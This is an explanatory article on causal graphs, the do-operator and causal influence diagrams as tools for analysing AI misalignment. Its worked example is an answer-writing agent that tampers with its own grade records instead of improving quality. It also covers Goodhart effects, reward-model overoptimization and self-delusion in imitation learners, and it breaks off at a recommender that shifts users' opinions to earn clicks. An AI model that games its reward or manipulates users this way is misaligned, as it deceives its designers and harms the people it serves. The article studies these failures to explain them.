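# Causal graphs and the do-operator in the analysis of AI misalignment

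## How a causal graph represents an agent, its reward and noise

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables may directly affect which others. Epidemiologists, statisticians and social scientists use these graphs to work out the effects of a treatment or policy, which can differ a good deal from what is correlated with it. Since about 2019, AI safety researchers have also used them to describe AI systems. The system's decision, its environment, the reward it maximises and the random noise between them are all variables in one graph. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers want, and a causal graph can show where its goal differs from theirs.

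The calculations depend on the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1990s. It distinguishes between observing that a variable has a certain value and setting the variable to that value from outside, a distinction that ordinary probability notation does not make.

An AI system writes answers, and a grader scores each one. Q is the true quality of an answer, and M is its measured score. The designers want high Q but can see only M.

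### Arrows, equations and noise terms

The causal graph of the grading process has a single arrow, Q → M, which makes Q a parent of M. A directed path is a route that follows the direction of the arrows. If a directed path leads from one variable to another, the first is an ancestor of the second, and the second is a descendant of the first. Causal graphs of this kind have no cycles, so no directed path leads from a variable back to itself.

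Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that the assumptions of a causal graph lie in the arrows it leaves out. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any influence, while a drawn arrow allows for an influence of any strength. Here, leaving out the arrow from M to Q means assuming that a grade has no effect on the answer it grades.

A structural causal model adds the numbers. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, builds one from four parts: background variables for factors outside the model, the variables inside it, a function for each inside variable that gives its value from its parents and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, whose version suits AI safety well, give each variable a background variable of its own and assume that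 these are independent of one another. Such a background variable is a noise term. For the grader the equations are

Q = e₁ and M = Q + e₂,

where both noise terms are standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The term e₁ stands for everything that makes one answer better than another. The term e₂ stands for everything besides quality that moves the score, such as a tired grader or an ambiguous rubric. Once the noise terms have values, the equations fix the rest, so all the randomness in the model sits in e₁ and e₂.

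The equals sign here means assignment. The second equation can be rearranged algebraically as Q = M − e₂, but as a causal statement that would mean scores produce quality. According to Pearl, the geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this ambiguity in the 1920s by drawing an arrow diagram beside the equations.

### Observing a score and setting a score

Suppose an answer comes back with M = 2. Conditioning means updating on that observation. M has variance 2 (one unit from quality, one from noise) and its covariance with Q is 1, so the standard formula for normal variables gives

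E[Q | M = 2] = (1/2) × 2 = 1.

On average, half of a high score is quality and half is luck.

Now suppose that somebody opens the database of grades and types in a 2. This is an intervention, do(M = 2). Pearl defines it by an edit to the model: delete the function for M, put the constant M = 2 in its place, and keep every other equation and the distribution of the noise terms as they were. The edited model is Q = e₁, M = 2. Quality is still e₁, whose mean is 0, so

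E[Q | do(M = 2)] = 0.

The same edit can also be written in terms of probabilities. Without the intervention, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, P(q) × P(m | q). Setting m by intervention removes its factor, P(m | q), and leaves P(q). Pearl calls the general rule truncated factorization, and it holds in any acyclic model with independent noise terms.

Unlike with M, observing Q = 2 and setting Q = 2 give the same expected score, 2. Pearl's do-calculus explains why. It has three rules, each with a condition to check on the graph. The first gives the condition for dropping an irrelevant observation. Under the second, P(m | do(q)) equals P(m | q) if Q and M are independent in the graph without the arrows leaving Q. This condition holds here, so observing quality and setting it lead to the same prediction about the score. Under the third, P(q | do(m)) equals P(q)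 if Q and M are independent in the graph without the arrows entering M. This condition also holds, so typing in a score has no effect on quality. Two teams proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them can remove the do-operator from a causal effect, then observational data and the graph alone do not determine that effect.

We can't infer the graph from recorded answers and scores alone. Suppose that in a second world M is generated first, as a normal variable with variance 2, and Q equals M/2 plus independent noise of variance 1/2. Q and M have the same joint distribution as in the first world, with variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, but do(M = 2) now gives an expected Q of 1. No amount of recorded data could distinguish the two worlds, whereas one experiment that overwrote scores could. Pearl similarly notes that we can't learn from the joint distribution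 of diseases and symptoms whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

The independence of the noise terms is also an assumption, and it can easily be false. For example, if confident writing tends to accompany better answers and also inflates the grader's score, e₁ and e₂ are correlated. With a covariance of 0.5, answers with Q = 2 score 3 on average, because e₂ averages 1 among them, while do(Q = 2) still gives an average of 2. The usual remedy for this confounding is to take the common cause out of the noise terms and draw it as a separate variable.

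A structural causal model can also answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) arranges causal questions in three layers, labelled seeing, doing and imagining, and counterfactuals belong to the third. If an answer had Q = 1 and M = 3, its e₂ must have been 2. With that noise term held fixed and Q set to 0, the same answer would have scored 2. Without the observation, the intervention do(Q = 0) gives an average score of 0.

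Textbooks describe an intervention on a variable either as cutting the arrows into it or as replacing its equation with a constant. These are different operations, since cutting arrows gives the same graph for do(M = 0) and do(M = 2). Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proved that they leave the same dependencies, and checked the proof in Lean 4, a programming language for computer-verified mathematics. The match holds for every intervention only if each arrow in the graph stands for a dependency that the equations use. A modeler who draws extra arrows to be safe will find unused ones left in the graph after the cutting. Makhija also proved that a variable's value depends only on interventions on itself and its ancestors, which again rules out changing Q by setting M. However, intervening on an ancestor may have no effect. If A is a coin flip, B copies A, and Y is 1 when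 A and B differ and 0 otherwise, then A is an ancestor of Y, but Y is 0 whatever value A is set to.

An older objection is that one already needs causal knowledge to recognise a clean intervention, meaning one that directly changes only its target variable. Heckerman and Shachter (1995) argue this in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, using the example of a person who receives a large sum of money and learns that it is stolen. If he does not care where money comes from, this directly changes only the variable "considers himself wealthy". For most people it also directly affects happiness, so it is not a clean intervention on wealth. Heckerman and Shachter prefer to start from decisions. They say a decision causes an outcome if the outcome can differ between the options, and that causal claims about other variables always refer to some set of available decisions. The objection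 also applies to AI systems, because an engineer who overwrites a reward may also reveal to the system that rewards can be overwritten. The do-operator gives the consequences of a clean intervention, but the modeler must judge whether a given act in the world is one.

### Soft interventions and d-separation

The intervention do(M = 2) cuts M off from everything that used to influence it. A soft intervention instead replaces a variable's function with another function of the same parents and the same noise term. For example, replacing M = Q + e₂ with M = Q + e₂ + 3 gives every answer three extra points. The score still rises and falls with quality, but a reader who does not know about the change and keeps halving scores to estimate quality will estimate an average quality of 1.5 when the true average is 0.

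The graph also determines whether one variable carries information about another, through a criterion called d-separation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) states it using three patterns of neighbouring nodes. In a chain, such as e₁ → Q → M, the first node carries information about the last unless we condition on the middle one. Once we know an answer's quality (Q), knowing the reasons for that quality (e₁) doesn't help predict its score (M). A fork, such as M ← Q → M′, works the same way. If a second grader gives the score M′ = Q + e₃, the two scores have a correlation of one half because both depend on Q, and the correlation vanishes among answers of equal quality.

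Conditioning has the opposite effect at a collider, where two arrows meet. In Q → M ← e₂, the answer's quality Q and the grader's error e₂ start out independent, and conditioning on the score M links them. Among answers with a score of exactly 2, e₂ equals 2 − Q, so better answers have a lower e₂. Conditioning on a descendant of M can also link them, but more weakly. Pearl gives the example of two independent coins that become dependent once a witness reports that at least one of them shows tails.

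A set of variables d-separates X from Y if conditioning on the set closes every path between them, including paths that run against the arrows. X and Y are then independent given the set in every model with that graph. If a path stays open, X and Y are dependent given the set in at least one model with that graph. The graph alone can therefore rule out a flow of information between X and Y, but confirming one requires the model's equations.

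### The agent as a decision node

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a causal graph by dividing the nodes into decisions (squares), utilities (diamonds) and chance variables (circles). Chance variables and utilities have functions and noise terms as before. A decision has no function until the agent supplies one, aiming to maximize the expected sum of the utilities.

The system that writes the answers makes one decision, D. It can either work, which adds 1 to Q, or adjust the score, which adds 3 to M and leaves Q unchanged. Its utility is M because its training rewards the score. In the drawing below, square brackets mark the decision, round brackets the chance variable and angle brackets the utility.

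```
[D] ────→ (Q) ────→ <M>
 │                   ↑
 └───────────────────┘
```

If the agent works, the equations are Q = e₁ + 1 and M = Q + e₂. If it adjusts, they are Q = e₁ and M = Q + e₂ + 3. Each option is a soft intervention on the original grading process: working changes the equation for Q, and adjusting changes the equation for M. The table shows the results alongside the two earlier calculations.

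| Case | Expected Q | Expected M |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observes M = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Somebody sets do(M = 2) | 0 | 2 |
| The agent works | 1 | 1 |
| The agent adjusts the score | 0 | 3 |

After adjusting, the agent gets an expected score of 3 and an expected quality of 0, though it could have delivered a quality of 1.

In this example, the misalignment is the arrow from the decision D to the utility M. Two directed paths lead from D to M, D → Q → M and D → M, and the second bypasses Q, the quality that the designers care about. If the arrow D → M were deleted, attempts at adjustment would do nothing and the expected score would equal the expected quality under either option. An agent that maximises M would then maximise Q as well.

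The graph does not show how much the arrow matters. If adjusting added b points instead of 3, the agent would adjust when b is greater than 1 and work when b is less, but the graph would be the same. A bypassing arrow therefore indicates only that some model with this graph goes wrong. Noise does not affect the agent's choice. Raising the variance of e₂ from 1 to 100 would leave the expected scores of the two options at 1 and 3. A noisy grader and a grader whose records can be tampered with are separate problems that need different fixes.

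### Two forms of Goodhart's law

Economists knew both problems before AI researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The extremal kind occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The quality-and-score example is a nearly pure case of the regressional and causal kinds, and adding the agent introduces the adversarial kind.

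Regressional Goodhart occurs when one selects on a noisy measure. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus normal noise, M = Q + e₂. Suppose the designers collect 100 answers from the original process and keep the one with the highest score. Its expected score is about 3.5 and its expected quality about 1.8. Selecting on the score still improves expected quality, but the result is lower than both the score and the quality of about 2.5 that selecting directly on quality would give.

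Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant call it the easiest kind to beat and recommend Bayes' rule. The two claims are about different quantities. Applying Bayes' rule here means halving the score, which corrects the estimate from 3.5 to 1.8. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so the shortfall against 2.5 remains.

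That mild result depends on the noise being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), analyse the same equation with other kinds of noise. They find only a weak Goodhart effect with normal noise. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, quality and score become negatively correlated among the highest scores, and harder selection then reduces quality. This is why a structural causal model includes the distribution of its noise terms. Assuming normal noise for convenience rules out this worst case.

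Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a shared cause of goal and measure, on a variable that lies between them, and on the measure itself. They call the last one metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not improve their learning. The intervention do(M = 2) is of this kind. It requires no noise. If e₂ were fixed at 0, the score would record quality perfectly, but overwriting the score would still leave quality at 0.

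The label depends partly on who does the overwriting. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve "causal Goodhart" for the party that owns the goal, whom they call the regulator. When the regulator rewards another agent for a high M and that agent finds another way to raise it, they call this a cobra effect and classify it as adversarial. The name comes from a story, possibly apocryphal, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The answer-writing agent that adjusts its score is an example of the cobra effect, since its designers gave it M as a goal and it used a cause of M that they had not considered. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the underlying mechanism is still metric manipulation.

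A subtler version, in which nobody tampers with a record, arises in training on human ratings. A reward model is a network that learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and developers then train another model to score well on its predictions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the informativeness of an answer makes it both longer and better. The graph is a fork, length ← informativeness → quality. A reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and optimisation against it then produces longer answers that are no better, because the optimiser has intervened on length, which has no effect on quality in this graph.

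### Information links and policies

The agent in the example observes nothing when it decides. An arrow into a decision, called an information link, shows what the agent observes when it makes that decision. Everitt and colleagues illustrate information links with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so the only information link comes from a fitness tracker's step count.

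For the answer-writing agent, let L be a chance variable for whether the grading records are locked or open, each with probability one half. Adjusting has no effect when the records are locked, so L has an arrow into M. Without an information link from L to D, the agent compares an expected score of 1 for working with 1.5 for adjusting, and always adjusts. With the link, it works when the records are locked and adjusts when they are open. Its expected score rises to 2, and the expected quality rises from 0 to 0.5. In this case the extra information also benefits the designers, because half of the time the agent learns that cheating will fail and works instead.

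"Work if locked, adjust if open" is a policy, a rule by which a decision depends on what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues formally define a policy as a function from the decision's parents and noise term to the available options, where the noise term lets the agent randomise. All the other variables already have functions of this form, so choosing a policy supplies the only missing function and turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model, to which conditioning and the do-operator apply as before.

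Observing the agent's decision now differs from intervening on it. An outsider who sees the agent work can conclude with certainty that the records are locked. If the outsider instead forces the agent to work, by do(D = work), they learn nothing about the records, and the probability that they are locked stays at one half. When the agent decided without seeing whether the records were locked, D had no parents, so observing and intervening gave the same probability.

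Calling M the agent's utility is a substantive modeling assumption, because an AI system may run with frozen parameters after training and receive no reward at all. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt and colleagues concede that such a system's utility is a kind of fiction, but defend it as useful for prediction because the system keeps acting as if it maximised the reward it had in training. This defence is reasonable but, as they acknowledge, it fits poorly when a system reasons badly or breaks down on unusual inputs.

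### A Markov decision process as a diagram

Most AI agents make many decisions in a row. The standard model for this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state. Each state brings a reward. Over three steps the causal influence diagram looks like this, with dotted lines for information links:

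```
 <R1>              <R2>              <R3>
  ↑                 ↑                 ↑
 (S1) ───────────→ (S2) ───────────→ (S3)
  ┊                 ↑ ┊               ↑
  └┄┄→ [A1] ────────┘ └┄┄→ [A2] ──────┘
```

The first state, S1, is drawn from an initial distribution. S2 depends on S1 and the action A1, and S3 depends on S2 and A2. The rewards R1, R2 and R3 each depend on the state at their own step, and the agent maximises their expected sum. Each action has one information link, from the current state. That link is enough for an agent that knows how the environment works, because S2 d-separates S1 from S3. Every path from S1 to S3 runs through S2, and conditioning on S2 blocks them all.

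Small changes to the graph produce other standard models. If the agent does not know the transition or reward probabilities, the graph needs nodes for the unknown parameters, with arrows into the states and rewards. Information links from past states and rewards to later actions then become essential, because past states and rewards are evidence about the parameters. If the agent cannot see the state, the graph needs an observation node at each step, and the information links start from the observations instead of the states.

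The modeler chooses how finely to divide the system into nodes, and this choice affects which causal paths the diagram shows. One could draw the answer-writing agent as a Markov decision process in which a single state node, S, contains both the quality (Q) and the score (M). The diagram would then show only one path, D → S → R. The arrow that bypasses Q becomes visible only when Q and M are separate nodes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes the choice as a trade-off between detail and the big picture. It also says that an accurate diagram should have a directed path from one node to another if and only if an outside intervention on the first could change the second. A coarse diagram can meet this condition and still hide the arrow that bypasses Q.

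### Where the formalism comes from

The diagrams descend from decision analysis and causal statistics. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the influence diagram to the mid-1970s, when it replaced unwieldy decision trees as a way for people to lay out their own choices. Its arrows did not have to be causal. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, Heckerman and Shachter (1994) give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half on either side, so a diagram that omits the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win, even though the bet helps determine who wins. They introduced the term "causal influence diagram" for diagrams that rule out such omissions. Pearl was developing structural causal models and the do-operator in the same years. Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to several decision-makers in *Multi-Agent Influence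 Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001). In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed the combination used in the grading example, in which every variable except the decisions has a function.

From 2019 onwards, Everitt and colleagues used influence diagrams, which had helped people make better decisions, to predict what a trained system would do, with graphical criteria for its incentives. They also drew proposed safety frameworks in one notation so that their differences would be visible in the arrows. For example, the diagrams distinguish two schemes for learning what a person wants that sound similar when described in words. In reward modeling, human feedback trains a model that computes the reward, so the feedback has an arrow into the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI system act in the same environment, and only the person knows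 the reward function. The person's actions have arrows into the next state and information links to the system's decisions, and the system never sees the reward.

Later researchers have added nodes for the rules that determine the variables. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the approach with models that can explicitly limit what an agent may decide and can be assembled from separately built parts. The multi-step version can express more than a Markov decision process with hidden states, because it does not assume that the agent forms its beliefs rationally. What the agent remembers can also be a variable in the graph, with a cost attached.

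## A sequence model that takes its own actions as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models are the best-known kind, but developers can also train a sequence model on recordings of an expert, such as a driver or a robot operator. The model can then act as an agent by predicting what the expert would do at each step and doing it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that this method can fail even when the predictions are perfect. An expert's actions are evidence about what the expert knows. If the model treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence, it becomes confident of things it has no real evidence for. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

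They open with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. It accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, but says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. The assistant's first answer was a guess, but people who write such a sentence have usually read the menu.

### One prize and one frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that box. Let Θ (theta) be the box with the prize, A the box that the player opens, and O the outcome.

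```
      (Θ)
     ↙   ↘
  (A) ──→ (O)
```

A model learns from many recorded games that include A and O but leave out Θ. It predicts the expert's games well. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1,

because the expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it is not. The model then averages over the two possible positions of the prize:

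P(prize | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

Now the model plays the game itself. It cannot observe Θ, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it conditions on A = 1, the same two lines apply and it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would do the same after picking box 2, but half of the time the box it picks will contain a frog.

The right calculation uses do(A = 1), since the choice came from a random draw and owed nothing to Θ. The intervention removes the factor P(A | Θ), so the prior stays as it was:

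P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = 1/2

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Two paths connect A and O in the graph. The path A → O is the effect of opening a box. The path A ← Θ → O is a fork, which makes Θ a confounder (a common cause of the action and the outcome). The false certainty came from conditioning on A, which lets information flow along both paths. The intervention do(A = 1) deletes the arrow from Θ to A, so only the effect of opening the box remains.

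Intervening corrects the model's forecast, but the model still picks the right box only half of the time. Intervening also lets the model learn from the result. If box 1 turns out to hold the frog, the intervening model concludes that the prize is in box 2. The conditioning model cannot make this update, because it gave the frog a probability of 0 and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

As with the answers and scores, the records alone do not determine the graph. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player pointed at, the records would look the same, but do(A = 1) would guarantee the prize. Ortega and colleagues make this point by reversing the arrow between Θ and A.

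### Thompson sampling

In a longer game the agent takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and receives an observation after each: o₁, o₂ and so on. Ortega and colleagues' rule is to condition on past observations and intervene on past actions, which means drawing the next action from

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁), …, do(aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ).

Suppose that Θ stays fixed throughout and that the expert's choice depends only on Θ. Ordinary conditioning multiplies the prior by two likelihoods per round, one for the action and one for the observation (∝ means "is proportional to"):

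P(θ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | θ) P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × … × P(aₜ | θ) P(oₜ | θ, aₜ).

An intervention replaces the rule behind each action, so every factor of the form P(a | θ) drops out:

P(θ | do(a₁), o₁, …, do(aₜ), oₜ) ∝ P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × … × P(oₜ | θ, aₜ).

The second formula still depends on the agent's actions, because what can be inferred from an observation depends on the action that produced it. However, the formula no longer counts the agent's choice of action as evidence.

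The probability of the next action is the expert's policy averaged over the possible values of θ, each weighted by this posterior. To sample from this average, the agent can draw a θ from the posterior and then do what the expert would do if that θ were true. This is Thompson sampling, a method of learning by trial and error that dates from 1933. The textbook version takes the best action for the drawn θ, whereas here the agent copies the expert, including any mistakes. Early draws vary a lot, so the agent explores. As observations accumulate, the draws concentrate on the true value. Ortega and colleagues derive the method from the causal rule instead of proposing it as a heuristic, and they cite results showing that it converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

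A conditioning model could sample in the same two steps, but it mistakenly treats each of its own draws as data when it updates the posterior.

### Five arms, twenty rounds

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. The best of the five arms pays with probability 0.75, and each of the others pays with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1.

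These numbers are enough to show how strong the feedback is. Each arm starts with a probability of 0.2 of being the best. Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. An intervening agent uses only the missing reward, and the probability that arm 3 is the best falls to

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08.

A conditioning agent also counts its own choice as evidence, and the probability rises to

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33.

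When the agent conditions on its own actions, each pull of an arm multiplies that arm's odds against any other arm by 6, and a missing reward only divides them by 3. A failed pull therefore doubles the odds, so the agent becomes more confident in the arm even if every pull fails.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. With conditioning, one run settled on arm 1, another pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds, and the third pulled arm 2 in 14. With intervention, all three runs ended up on arm 1, which received 14 of their combined 15 pulls in the last five rounds.

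Six runs can illustrate a mechanism but are too few to show how often it does harm. If the two methods were equally good and four of the six runs ended on arm 1, both failures would occur under conditioning one time in five by chance. The printed runs also fit the stated probabilities poorly. A model imitating this expert never gives any arm a probability above 0.6, so the 18 consecutive pulls of arm 3 had at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Perhaps the runs used a more reliable expert than the text describes. The calculation of the odds is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these runs.

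### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A trained network has no explicit graph from which to delete an arrow. Ortega and colleagues therefore build the intervention into the training. At the start of each training game the program draws a value of θ and shows it to the expert but not to the agent. Two kinds of training signal follow:

- **Factual teaching** applies to observations. The agent predicts the next observation, and its loss is −log of the probability that it gave to what actually happened.
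- **Counterfactual teaching** applies to actions. The agent predicts the expert's action and then samples an action of its own, which goes into the history. Only then does the expert reveal what it would have done at that point, and the agent's loss is −log of the probability that it gave to that answer. Nobody carries out the expert's action.

This works because the agent chose all its past actions without seeing θ. In these histories, its choices carry no information about θ, so the ordinary conditional probabilities the network learns equal the interventional ones. In the box game, the agent opens box 1 and finds the prize there half the time, so training moves its forecast to 1/2. If the game allows a second try after the agent finds a frog in box 1, the expert always names box 2, and the agent learns to switch.

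An older algorithm, DAgger, also has an expert label the situations a learner encounters through its own actions. These labels are meant to cover situations missing from the expert's demonstrations, and they help less as the learner's predictions become exact. But when there is a hidden confounder, the learner still needs such labels, no matter how accurate it is or how large the dataset is.

Recorded demonstrations cannot provide the counterfactual signal. If the agent opens box 2 in a recorded game where the expert opened box 1, the record does not show what would have happened next. The trainer could switch to a recorded game that begins with box 2, but in all of those games the prize is in box 2. More records would not help, because the frog never appears in any of the expert's games.

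In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem that requires assumptions about the confounder. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) solve part of this problem under one set of assumptions. In their example of airline pricing, experts know about seasonal demand, which the dataset omits, but not about changing operating costs, which also move prices. If the effect of costs simply adds to the price the experts intended, and costs far enough apart in time are independent, older parts of the history can be used to separate the intended price from the effect of costs. However, to guess what only the experts knew, the learned policy still relies on a history that includes past actions, which is where self-delusion starts. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a complete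 graphical condition for when copying recorded behaviour can match an expert's performance.

Some recent training methods for language models resemble counterfactual teaching. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student is given only a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is usually also given a verified solution, and it supplies target probabilities for each next word of the student's attempt. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the best the student can do is match the teacher's average over the hidden context, which is the same kind of average that Thompson sampling draws from. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model had begun an answer that went wrong, the teacher could still reach the right result in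 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student.

Imitating a better-informed teacher also creates a problem that the do-operator does not solve. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites a result from robotics that such imitation can produce provably poor policies. Suppose that players in the box game may peek into a box for a small fee. An expert who knows the prize's location never peeks, so an agent trained on the expert's answers never learns to peek, although peeking would be its best move.

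### When the error disappears

The error depends on Θ staying hidden. If the agent observes Θ, conditioning on it blocks the fork A ← Θ → O, so conditioning and intervening on the action give the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations are often rich enough to reveal the task, and they expect self-delusion to have little effect in many practical domains. In the bandit problem, suppose the best arm gave a reward with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.05. A missing reward would divide the odds that an arm is the best one by 19. This outweighs the factor of 6 by which the agent raises those odds when it treats its own pull as evidence, so even a conditioning agent would tend to abandon bad arms.

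It also matters whether anything outside the text depends on the hidden variable. A language model writing a novel can safely treat its own earlier sentences as evidence about the plot, since no fact in the world could contradict them. The fast-food assistant can't safely do the same, because the restaurant has a real menu that could contradict what it said.

Sometimes the hidden variable is the skill of whoever produced the data. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins with probability 1/2 whatever follows, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its developers then condition it on winning. Random players win with three diamonds 1/8 of the time and after a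 first heart 1/4 of the time, so the model starts with a diamond with probability

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

The model usually plays a heart first, even though playing three diamonds in a row would guarantee a win. It does this because players in the training data who start with a diamond will probably ruin the hand later, and the model takes its own first card as evidence of how it will play. Douglas and colleagues prove that the model converges to an optimal policy if developers repeatedly retrain it on its own winning games.

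### Evidence from trained models

Douglas and colleagues also tested self-delusion directly, using a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and five had settings that only the experts knew. Because the experts always set those five correctly, the network learned to expect the lock to open even after its own guesses. Retraining it on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, cut a measure of the gap between its forecasts and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. As in the box game, retraining improved the forecast without supplying the missing knowledge. It required only the outcomes of the network's own actions, with no expert. Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model or more expert games would not have helped.

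Language models show related behaviour, though the experiments do not control what the writers of the training text knew. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, then asked again with its first answer either shown or hidden. Most second prompts also contained advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the correct rise is zero because a model's own answer adds no information.

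The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. This complicates the explanation, because a model that simply conditioned on all text alike would not distinguish between the two sources. Gemma gave weight only to its own answer, which provided no evidence, even though another model's answer would have provided some. Kumaran and colleagues instead suggest a tendency towards self-consistency.

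In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models kept a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. The researchers replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The list was in the prompt, so no fact about the task was hidden. If there is a confounder here, it is the kind of writer, as in the card game. A history full of mistakes would be evidence of a careless writer, and a good predictor would continue in the same style.

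Robots and driving systems that learn by imitation often repeat their previous action, which researchers call the copycat problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it as a persistent hazard that more data does not remove, because in the classic cases copying is an exact solution of the imitation task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in language models playing bandits. They gave the models histories of random choices in which one action recurred up to 100 times. The smallest Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters) chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, so scale reduces this form of copying. But the larger model also explored little and settled early on the best arm it had tried.

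Reinforcement learning should help, because it trains a model on the consequences of its own actions. In Schmied and colleagues' experiment, it cut the small model's copying from 70% to 35% after short histories, but copying stayed high after long ones. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained this way on bandits earned more than before, but were also more likely to abandon the best arm permanently. The improvement was clearest in the running-sum test, where Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The training may reward success rather than likely continuations, or the models may be less influenced by earlier turns because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. But in Kumaran and colleagues'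 test, OpenAI's o1-preview, which also learned to reason by reinforcement learning, still kept its first answer more often when it could see that answer.

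## A recommender that changes its users' opinions

In the box game, opening a box did not move the prize, but the posts a content recommender shows can change the people who read them. If the recommender is rewarded for clicks, and people with certain opinions click more, it can earn more reward by changing its users' opinions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use this case to define several kinds of incentive and show how to look for each in a causal influence diagram.

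### Posts, opinions and clicks

The designers of the recommender want it to match posts to each user's interests, and they measure success by clicks. They do not want it to show polarising posts that make users click more predictably. The diagram looks like this, with a dotted line for the information link:

```
 (original opinion) ──→ (influenced opinion) ──→ <clicks>
          │                    ↑                    ↑
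          ↓                    │                    │
 (model of opinion) ┄┄→ [posts to show] ────────────┘
```

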